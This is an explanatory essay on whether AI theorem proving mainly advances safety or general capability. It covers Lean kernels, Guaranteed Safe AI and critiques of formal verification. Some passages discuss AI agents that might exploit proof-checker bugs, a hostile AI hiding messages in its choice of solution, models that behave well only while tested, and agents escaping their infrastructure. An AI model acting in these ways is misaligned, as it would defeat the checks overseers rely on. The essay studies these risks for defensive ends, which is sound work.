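# Does Progress in AI Theorem Proving Make AI Safer or Mainly More Capable?

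## What AI theorem proving is and how its value for safety can be judged

AI theorem proving is the use of artificial intelligence to find mathematical proofs. A proof is a chain of reasoning that establishes a statement from starting assumptions. The statement can be about a computer program or a chip as well as about numbers or shapes, which is why the subject interests people who worry about the safety of advanced AI. If proofs become easy to produce, engineers could prove that critical software behaves as intended, and perhaps one day prove things about AI systems themselves. But an AI system that reasons well enough to prove hard theorems may also reason well about other things, including AI research. People who share a concern for safety therefore disagree about whether to speed up this technology.

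### Formal and informal proof

Most mathematics is informal. Textbooks and research papers mix symbols with ordinary language, and the reader fills in the steps the author left out. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that the symbols in such a text depend on the surrounding prose for part of their meaning. A formal proof uses a logical language with fixed rules for what counts as a statement and what counts as a valid step, so a computer can check every step.

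People (and now AI systems) write formal proofs in software that goes by the name of a proof assistant. The common ones are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, formerly Coq. Lean appears most often in recent AI work, helped by Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems on which new proofs can build. Here is a complete theorem from the home page of Lean:

```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n ! := by
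  intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The first line means "for every natural number n, zero is less than n factorial", where n factorial is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The proof comes after the word "by". It takes an arbitrary n and uses induction, showing that the claim holds for zero and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Both cases are finished with `grind`, a tactic that uses the definition of factorial here. A tactic is a command that carries out a stretch of routine reasoning automatically. Each tactic replaces the current goal with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

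Tactics can be elaborate and have bugs, but this matters less than one might expect, because every tactic must produce a fully spelled-out proof, which then goes to the kernel. The kernel is the small, trusted part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, and according to the Lean manual it does nothing else. In his slides *Lean*, the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura, tries the false claim that reversing the list 1, 2, 3 leaves it unchanged, and the kernel rejects it.

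Lean is also a programming language, so the same kernel can check proofs about programs. Its library contains a sorting function, `mergeSort`, and Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas* lists what its developers have proved about it. They have proved one theorem that the output is in order and another that it is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same items, each the same number of times. Both theorems hold for every list, however long, which no amount of testing could establish.

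Together, these two theorems form a small specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Formal verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Specifying sorting takes both theorems, because a function that always returns an empty list has ordered output, and one that returns its input unchanged keeps every item. The ordering theorem also assumes that the comparison between items is consistent (if a may come before b, and b before c, then a may come before c) and can rank any two items, so a programmer who supplies a defective comparison gets no guarantee of order. Neither theorem covers how long the sort takes. More generally, according to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone had in mind. This limit matters more outside textbook examples, since most software has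 no formal specification to begin with.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and 50 moves are available at each step. A prover then has about $10^{34}$ sequences of moves to search, while a checker given the right sequence has only 20 steps to check. No general method removes this gap. Yang and colleagues note that theorem proving in any sufficiently expressive formal system is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Human and AI provers have to rely on heuristics about which moves look promising.

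The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme example so far. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and can be stated in one line: wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known cases at the negative even numbers, the real part of the point is one half. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records how long independently written kernels took to check the whole proof. One accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

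So a person who wants to trust the result has to read that line and the definitions behind it, but can leave checking the 17 million lines to the kernels. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint certificate published a day after the release, uses four criteria. Two concern the statement, requiring that Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is the right one and that the code proves exactly that version. The other two are that the code compiles and that the proof is valid. A person can trust the result on this basis without understanding the proof. The Chinese science news site 科学网, in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), reported that the prose version runs to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge and Claude did not publish it because of its length.

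Software engineers have less reason to mind an unreadable proof. In *We have proof automation now*, the programmer Adam Langley (2026) observes that once the statement is correct, only the existence of the proof matters, at least in theory. In practice, people must repair proofs when code changes, and a sufficiently tangled proof can overwhelm the checker. Verification stayed rare because writing proofs took so much labour, which AI provers are meant to reduce. The standard example is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (not a proof kernel). Langley reports that its engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and Yang and colleagues put the verification work at more than 20 person-years.

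All of this depends on the proof kernel. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in 2026 of newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner, who works on Lean, had seen no agent try this without an explicit request, but considered the bugs serious enough to build a new checker, con-leche. It comes with a formal proof that, if standard set theory is consistent, it never accepts a proof of a false statement. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean now includes four additional kernels, including con-leche. A false proof could pass a full check only if a bug affected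 all the kernels at once. The compilers underneath could still have faults, and people could still misread the statement being proved.

### The checker as a source of reward

The kernel's proof checking is also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. The kernel can score formal proofs automatically, giving no credit to a proof that is plausible but wrong. Essays and business plans have to be scored by human raters, who are slow and expensive, or by another model, which can give fluent nonsense a high score.

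Yang and colleagues describe the simplest version, expert iteration. A model attempts a set of unsolved problems, the kernel picks out the valid proofs, and those proofs become training data for the next round. When they wrote, in 2024, the gains tended to fade after a few rounds. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, went further. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, explained in the magazine Asterisk how it was trained. Proofs written in Lean were scarce, so DeepMind had a language model translate ordinary mathematics into Lean (autoformalization) and used Lean to discard whatever failed its checks. Some translations no longer matched the original problem, but they were still valid reasoning about some problem and so could be used for training. One part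 of the system then set problems for another part to solve, starting with easier variants of a hard problem and working up.

Feedback from the proof checker helps AI during use as well as during training. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 account from the software verification company Galois, describes a general coding agent that writes a Lean proof, runs the checker, reads the error messages and tries again, often until the proof passes. Lean's strictness makes it tedious for people but gives the agent detailed information about its mistakes. The strict checking that makes formal proofs trustworthy also makes mathematics unusually well suited to training AI, and much of the disagreement about safety starts from this fact.

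### Where provers stand in late 2026

AlphaProof was a specialised system built around Lean, but more recent advances owe a great deal to general models that also write prose and ordinary code. The Galois account records surprise in 2025 that a general agent could do formal proof at all, but also the impression that the work had gone more slowly than it would have by hand. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean* that by early 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. In early September the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that Anthropic had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem the week before and "hardly caused a stir".

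OpenAI followed in October with a release of 722 mathematics papers. About 45 per cent of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. It reports that the authors have since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error. The post also warns readers to run some tests on AI-generated Lean code before trusting it. There is now little dispute about AI's ability to prove theorems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a statement by seven mathematicians close to Lean, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI remarkably good at it, both formally and informally. They worry that people will now rush to formalize everything and do it badly.

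The prominence of general models makes the safety question harder to answer. A funder could hope to advance a specialised prover that only writes Lean without advancing much else. When the same model proves theorems and does software engineering, it is harder to separate progress in mathematics from progress in general capability.

### Differential technological development

The usual framework for such mixed technologies comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, because there are many independent powers and no ban would be fully effective. But people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and possibly in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies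 and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially technologies that reduce the hazards of others. For biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons. The EA Forum entry *Differential progress* explains that Bostrom offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole.

Bostrom counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries are the ones making them. But the framework alone does not settle how to classify a technology. In the same paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening because he thought it would help against other risks, whereas many people who now apply the framework to AI treat faster general capability as the hazard. AI theorem proving is hard to classify for a different reason, which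 is that one piece of work may advance both a protective technology (verification) and a hazardous one (general capability).

A simple accounting rule makes the comparison explicit. Backing a prover is worthwhile if the benefit of having verification some months earlier exceeds the harm of general AI capability arriving some months earlier, with both scaled by additionality, the share of an outcome that would not have happened without the backing. In symbols, the differential safety value of a project is

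$$V = a_v\, m_v\, B - a_c\, m_c\, H$$

Here $m_v$ is the number of months by which the project brings usable verification forward, and $B$ is the benefit of each month; $m_c$ is the number of months by which it brings general capability forward, and $H$ is the harm of each month. The factors $a_v$ and $a_c$ are the additionality of the verification and capability speed-ups, respectively.

This example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. A project brings verification forward by 6 months, at a benefit of 2 units a month, and general capability forward by 1 month, at a harm of 10 units a month. Additionality is one half for both. The benefit is $0.5 \times 6 \times 2 = 6$ and the harm is $0.5 \times 1 \times 10 = 5$, for a net benefit of 1. If the project instead brings general capability forward by 2 months, the harm doubles to 10 and the total becomes $-4$. The break-even point is 1.2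 months, so about six more days of acceleration would cancel the net benefit, and that is far less than anyone could measure.

When additionality is the same on both sides, it changes the size of $V$ but never its sign. A funder who pays for work that would have happened anyway wastes money and does little harm or good. Additionality can reverse the answer only when it differs between the two sides. Suppose commercial laboratories would have delivered nearly all of the general capability regardless, so that $a_c$ is 0.1 while $a_v$ stays at 0.5. The project with the 2-month speed-up then scores $6 - 2 = +4$.

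The rule is crude. It gives every month the same value, but verification that arrives after a dangerous system is in use may be worth very little, and a month gained just before such a system appears may matter more than a year gained long before. There are also no good estimates of $B$ or $H$. The rule still helps locate a disagreement, because two people who reach opposite conclusions must differ on at least one of the terms.

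### Four positions and the questions between them

People who think that easily produced proofs make safe AI possible expect a large $B$. The most ambitious of them support Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that seeks quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. Sceptics reply that proofs do not cover the main dangers, so $B$ would be small however fast verification arrives. Others expect the largest benefit in safety theory, where mathematical AI could help researchers work out what a safe system would be. They believe it helps this work more than it helps capabilities. Opponents of mathematical AI regard it as capabilities research and think $m_c$ is large enough to outweigh the other terms.

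Much of the dispute comes down to questions of fact:

- Does training on mathematics make models better at other tasks, an effect that researchers call transfer?
- Does skill at proving theorems help to automate AI research, which would raise $m_c$ much further?
- Does cheap proof help the people who defend computer systems more than the people who attack them?
- How far does the shortage of specifications limit what anyone can verify?
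- Does formal mathematics give more safety for the same added capability than informal mathematics does?
- Who already pays for AI mathematics, and how much of it would happen without money from funders who care about safety?

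## The case that cheap proof makes safe AI possible

Most work on AI safety tries either to train good behaviour into a model or to find bad behaviour by testing. Supporters of provable safety doubt that either method can work on a system more capable than the people who train and test it. They want proof that a system is safe, and they expect AI to produce that proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI", makes the boldest case for this approach. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro heads Beneficial AI Research.

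### The argument from impossibility

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the habit of mind of security engineers, who assume that an intelligent adversary will look for every weakness. Leading laboratories may train their own models well, but anyone can download an open model and use it for harm. Defences therefore have to work against a hostile AI, however intelligent it is. The argument then runs as follows:

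1. No degree of intelligence allows a system to prove a false statement or to do something physically impossible.
2. A small program that people understand can check a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it.
3. People can therefore write down safety requirements and build machines that act only on a valid proof that the action meets them.
4. A hostile AI may deceive its human overseers, but it cannot get a prohibited action past such a machine.

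They cite Metamath, a proof system with a very simple language, to show how small the trusted program can be. Its checker takes about 300 lines of Python. In a talk later that year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" here means that the laws of physics rule the harm out, not that the case would persuade a judge. This is a strong claim, because a proof is about a mathematical description of a machine, and the machine may not match its description. Much of the later work addresses that mismatch.

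The word "only" in the subtitle depends on a further argument from Gödel's completeness theorem. A computer has finitely many states, so if it is safe in some precise sense, a proof of this exists, even if the proof amounts to checking every state. If no proof exists, some sequence of events breaks the safety property, and a capable adversary may find it. The logic is sound but supports less than the subtitle claims, because failing to find a proof does not show that none exists, and the shortest proof might be too long for any computer to store. It still follows that people who expect a superhuman adversary should design systems with proof in mind from the beginning.

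### Proof-carrying code and compliant hardware

The software half of the proposal is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it will satisfy a given specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. The receiver does not have to know or trust the sender. Early uses covered modest properties, such as never treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to much richer requirements, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They divide the work into discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they had left out, and AI would do the rest.

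An attacker could still run dangerous code on a computer that skips the check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore add provably compliant hardware, physical devices that check every action against a formal rule before taking it. A compliant AI chip would not run any program without a valid proof. They give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. With compliant hardware everywhere, the group would have to defeat every one of three barriers, because the data centre would not run the uncertified AI, the DNA synthesizer would not make the sequence and the drones would not take off.

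Some devices of this kind need only short specifications. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest AI chips that work only in a permitted location, expire after a set time or can be switched off remotely, and sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. They also warn that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads memory in a pattern that causes nearby bits to flip. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro proposes having AI write code that provably never uses such patterns. This would protect a machine from its own software, but an attacker who physically has the machine is harder to stop.

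### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Requiring complete proof would exclude most systems that deal with weather, markets or people. Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI. They call a system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system, or each output it produces, satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation never happens or an upper limit on the probability of one.

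They argue against relying on tests because every test result assumes that future conditions will resemble the test conditions. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but this may stop being true if other drivers become more aggressive around it. An AI system that can recognise a test could also behave well only while someone is testing it. A guarantee relative to a world model also depends on assumptions, but the developers have to write them down, so regulators and rivals can dispute them.

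The framework grades each part by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
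| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a method that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9, which requires a sound limit on the probability of failure, includes ordinary machine-checked proof. They consider level 9 enough for such a proof because people only have to understand the checker. Developers can also mix levels within one system, for example by using a rigorous model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby.

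### A controller for a power grid

Electricity grids are a favourite example because engineers already know the physics and have precise safety limits. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, imagines an AI that decides when to charge batteries and how to route power. The specification would contain rules such as "voltage never falls below this level" and "there are always this many minutes of backup power". The world model would describe how the grid responds to the controller and to events outside its control:

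$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad w_t \in W$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the grid at step $t$, $u_t$ is the controller's action, and $w_t$ stands for demand, wind and equipment failures. The set $W$ contains every combination of these that the model allows. If $S$ is the set of states that meet the specification, the verifier has to show that

$$x_t \in S \quad \text{for every } t \le T \text{ and every } w_0, \dots, w_{T-1} \in W,$$

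where $T$ is the number of steps that the guarantee covers. The model does not have to predict the wind. It only has to include whatever the wind might do. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), the fullest defence of the framework, calls this a sound over-approximation: the model may allow things that never happen, but it must not leave out things that do.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a battery holds 60 megawatt-hours (MWh), and the specification requires it to hold at least 30. In the world model, wind power falls short by at most 20 megawatts (MW). The controller proposes to cover any shortfall from the battery for an hour without recharging. In the worst case the battery falls to 40 MWh, so the verifier approves the plan. It would reject a two-hour plan, which could leave only 20 MWh.

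If the wind falls short by 35 MW, the battery could drop to 25 MWh within the hour, which would breach the specification even though the proof contained no mistake. Dalrymple therefore wants to monitor continuously whether the real grid still matches the model. If the shortfall exceeds 20 MW, a monitor hands control to a simple backup system, which takes 15 minutes to start a gas plant. Even if this happens at the end of the hour and the shortfall is 40 MW, the battery loses 10 MWh in those 15 minutes and still holds exactly 30 MWh. The backup relies on a weaker assumption, that the shortfall is at most 40 MW, and the main controller only has to keep enough charge in the battery for the backup to recover.

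Short horizons also make the guarantee more reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps should hold with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand and the system makes a decision every five minutes, this lower bound is 98.8 per cent over an hour but only 75 per cent over a day.

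Verifiers can already do part of this job. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes how a verifier can put an upper bound on the worst violation of grid constraints, over a range of inputs, by a network that chooses generator settings. Exact methods generally handle only moderately sized networks and linear constraints, whereas a real grid's equations are non-linear. Other tools calculate conservative bounds instead. A tutorial on one of them, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), shows how to certify that a small neural controller keeps a system stable or inside a safe region. There is demand for such results, since the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting AI control of small devices such as home batteries, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project.

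### Why the argument needs better provers

The argument so far doesn't require AI to write the proofs. People wrote them for decades, but the labour that went into seL4 shows why nobody was going to verify the world's infrastructure by hand. When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, the best result they could cite was a 2022 system from Meta that proved 82.6 per cent of Metamath theorems. They expected provers to improve quickly, partly because programs can be broken into pieces that are proved separately. A proof that takes 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion candidates, but if it splits into two separate halves of 20 choices, there are only about two million candidates in total.

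The old objection that verification costs too much is now weak for many kinds of software. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops the Lean proof assistant, reports in slides that a project to verify part of the programming language Move took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how a specialist in formal methods, working alone with AI agents on consumer subscriptions, took five weeks to build and verify a system from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The specialist does not claim that other people could do the same.

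The AI that writes the proofs does not have to be trustworthy. Omohundro describes asking an untrusted AI, on untrusted hardware in an untrusted country, for both an answer and a proof that the answer is correct. If the checker accepts the proof, what the AI proved is true whatever its motives, but those motives could still affect which answer it gave. When many programs meet a specification, a hostile AI can choose one that also does something the specification failed to forbid, or use its choice to send a hidden message. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few engineering problems have a unique solution, so Ammann also suggests a looser rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

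### Verified code in place of neural networks

A large language model has billions of learned numbers and no specification, and proving anything important about its behaviour looks hopeless at present. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using the network only to learn. They observe that neural networks are exceptionally good at learning, but that an algorithm, once learned, can run as ordinary software. The network would find the algorithm, AI would rewrite it as conventional code with a proof, and people would use that code instead of the network.

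There are two ways to do the rewriting. The network can write the program itself, as a scientist writes down a law of motion. Or another AI can extract the algorithm from the network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a system may need to be at least an AGI before it can turn everything it has learned into code, which could be too late for the method to help.

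Two years later, Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025) presented this as the main plan. People would write a specification, AI would write the code and the proof, and a small checker would confirm the result, an approach Tegmark calls vericoding. In early benchmarks, AI succeeded on 27 to 82 per cent of tasks, depending on the language. By analogy, if a scientist invents a better way to steer a rocket, we ask for the code and verify it rather than putting the scientist at the controls. Tegmark also conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. Cats cannot write down any of what they know and people can write down some of it, so a superintelligence might be able to write down most.

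The argument depends heavily on this conjecture, and the evidence for it is an analogy. Steering a rocket is a favourable case, because the goal is precise and the physics is known. It is much less clear what verified program could replace a network that recognises a tumour or advises a patient. A network's knowledge could perhaps be exported as millions of lines of code, but without a specification of "good advice", no one could prove that the code gives it.

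### From safe AI systems to safe products of AI

The emphasis of this work has changed since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of "proof-carrying AGI" that would provably never lie, escape or invent biological weapons. By 2025 Ammann was explaining that Guaranteed Safe AI treats a powerful model as an untrusted source of proposals and verifies those proposals, without seeking guarantees about the model itself. The 2024 framework already allowed this, so the change narrows the original programme more than it reverses it. Ammann considers the approach suitable for power grids, supply chains and cybersecurity but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify what is safe.

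The largest current projects follow this narrower course. In April 2026 the messaging service Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a project to verify Signal's protocol and code in Lean. According to de Moura, Signal protects the messages of more than 100 million people. In the approach Tegmark (2026) describes in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, people write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. The project's tools also list every unproved assumption, so users can see what they are still taking on trust. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme that Ammann now directs, likewise aims to provide guarantees for the code, control systems and models that AI produces.

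Verified products can still help to control AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formally verifying the infrastructure on which companies train and run their models, because an AI agent might try to exploit weaknesses in the system that contains it. Verifying that system would rule out whole classes of escape routes without anyone having to understand the model.

Checking agents' actions as they happen is less advanced. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that only runtime monitoring had demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees extend one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete the task safely.

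Some researchers have kept the original ambition. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include cryptographers, is seeking precise definitions of safety and mechanisms that would make future frontier systems safe by design. For now, it offers a research agenda.

### What would have to be true

The full argument, in which proof keeps superhuman AI under control, depends on all of these conditions:

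- People can write specifications that rule out the disasters they fear, and not just something similar.
- The world model includes everything that could really happen, or a monitor notices the difference in time for a backup to recover.
- AI can prove, at an acceptable price, that systems of realistic size meet their specifications.
- The checker, and the compilers and chips underneath it, have no flaw that a superhuman adversary can exploit.
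- Verified systems are useful enough that people do not simply choose more capable unverified ones.
- Every dangerous action has to pass a check, because nobody can get unrestricted chips, laboratory equipment or weapons elsewhere.
- All this is in place before anyone builds an AI that could do the damage.

Progress in theorem proving most directly affects how hard proofs are to produce, and recent results are strong for software but weak for large neural networks. It also helps engineers verify the checker and the chips. It does much less for specifications and world models. AI can draft them and search for counterexamples, but people still have to judge whether they describe the right thing, and critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that this is feasible for the most serious dangers. Universal checking is mostly a political problem. Proofs could make a treaty easier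 to enforce, because rival countries could confirm without trusting each other that, for instance, a data centre had stayed below an agreed computing limit. But someone would still have to persuade those countries to replace their hardware.

A more modest argument is that verifying even a single piece of software can be useful. Verifying an encryption library, for example, helps everyone who uses it, whether or not the rest of the world adopts compliant chips. This requires only a good specification, a capable prover and a sound checker. Dalrymple and colleagues value such partial successes and present Guaranteed Safe AI as one part of a portfolio. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment. On this view, the benefit of cheap proof, $B$ in the accounting rule, is smaller than Tegmark and Omohundro hoped but considerably more likely.

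Even a large $B$ would not settle whether to speed up provers, because doing so might also advance general capability. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested addressing this by training a prover only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it would learn little about the outside world and have little opportunity to seek power. Nobody has shown that such a system is impossible, but the provers that made verification cheap in 2026 are mostly general models.

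## The case that proofs do not reach the main dangers

Some people who work on AI safety accept that AI has become very good at proving theorems but expect this to do little to make AI safer. Proving a system safe requires a mathematical description of the system, its surroundings and what "safe" means, and they doubt that anyone can produce one for the worst dangers.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes this case in the most detail. Dickson describes five limitations and concludes that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Omohundro replied in the comments. Ammann later responded to Dickson and to a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist who joined Anthropic.

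### A proof is about a model

The first limitation Dickson describes is that proofs are about symbols, and a physical machine can behave differently from its symbolic description. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, flawless software would cut the chance of failure from 50 per cent to about 40.

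Dickson also argues that proving a self-driving car will not crash must be impractical, because such a proof would be worth a fortune and nobody is selling one. This argument has weakened a little since 2024, because the cost of proofs was one of the obstacles and has fallen sharply, but lower costs do not make traffic any easier to model.

Omohundro replied that engineers already get reliable results from inexact models. The world has about five million bridges, and people design them using equations, tables of material properties and rules whose limits they know. An AI could encode those rules in Lean and attach to each design a proof that it follows them. Ammann likewise names passenger aviation and railways as fields where such guarantees are already useful or soon will be.

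Another participant in the discussion objected that the rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably find a design that satisfied every rule and still collapsed. A hostile AI would look for such a design, and Omohundro agrees that today's engineering standards would probably not withstand such an AI. The record of bridges is therefore good evidence that approximate models can cope with ordinary loads and wear, but much weaker evidence that they can cope with an intelligent opponent, which is the case Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs for.

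It can also be hard to decide what belongs in the model. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and Omohundro cited this as a failure that better-verified design could prevent. A critic replied that proving the ship would keep its power is hopeless at the level of basic physics, and trivial on a circuit diagram because power sources there never fail. Omohundro answered that designers can limit the probability of a failure and the damage it does, for instance with an anchor that drops when the ship's systems go down. That seems sensible, but someone has to think of the failure before anyone can prove that the anchor deals with it.

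### Viruses, brains and missing data

The second limitation is that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Dickson's main example is the DNA synthesizer that Tegmark and Omohundro want to make provably safe. Dickson argues that proving a sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a cell of two billion atoms, perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind. It covered 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal cell", which is much simpler than a human one. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a simulation of it would have to cover years. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because a true statement can mislead when someone repeats it out of context.

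Ammann thinks that this asks for too much precision. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that no pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells lets it in. Checking each pair involves a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, not a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says that it is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson had mentioned that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells by gene editing, and some toxins do damage without entering a cell.

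Omohundro's answer avoids the biology altogether. A biosafety board would keep a list $L$ of permitted sequences, and the manufacturer would prove only that

$$\text{for every sequence } s: \quad \text{the machine makes } s \;\Rightarrow\; s \in L.$$

This is a theorem about software and hardware, which is much closer to what engineers can already do. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers would have to wait for approval of new ones. A customer might also join permitted fragments into a forbidden sequence, so the board would have to consider combinations. Still, this answers the objection, because the verified system would stop an AI from ordering smallpox even if nobody could simulate the disease.

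Dickson's third limitation is that even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replies that only exact predictions need exact data. Suppose a car is travelling at between 19 and 21 metres per second and its brakes slow it by at least 6 metres per second every second. It will stop within $21^2 / (2 \times 6) \approx 37$ metres, whatever its exact speed. Models can also leave out most of the detail. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beats most people, but its designers have not proved a limit on the error that the springs introduce.

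This reply works when small errors stay small. If an error of one millimetre doubles every hour, it grows to almost 17 kilometres in a day, and any range that reflects the uncertainty soon includes nearly every outcome. Ammann accepts this and recommends Guaranteed Safe AI for fields where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate. Problems that depend on what individual people do are mostly outside its scope.

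### How strong a guarantee has to be

Dickson thought advocates were promising that harm would never happen. Martinez Suñe, commenting on the post, called this inaccurate because the framework also accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. Tegmark wants the law to require at least such a limit, banning AGI without quantitative safety bounds just as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

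Dickson replied that even a 1 per cent chance of failure is too high for a DNA synthesizer, since one failure could be catastrophic and attackers will keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would do better. Dickson also suspects that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would need almost as detailed a model as a guarantee with near certainty.

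The last point seems right for hostile action. A probability bound is valid only if the model includes whatever the attacker might do, so settling for a probability still requires a sound model. Probabilities are more useful for random failures, such as worn-out parts, where engineers have statistics and nobody is trying to cause them.

Dickson's fourth limitation is about timing. In 2024 Dickson already expected AI to help with proofs, but not much with models of the world, on which experts had spent millions of hours. In Dickson's view, an AI at the level of a human expert would not improve those models quickly, and a superintelligence would arrive too late to help. Ammann is more hopeful and expects AI assistants to speed up modelling soon. AI's mathematical results in 2026 show that it can reason far beyond the level Dickson had in mind. But they are weak evidence about how soon AI could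 produce a trustworthy model of an infection, because such a model depends on measurements and mathematics does not.

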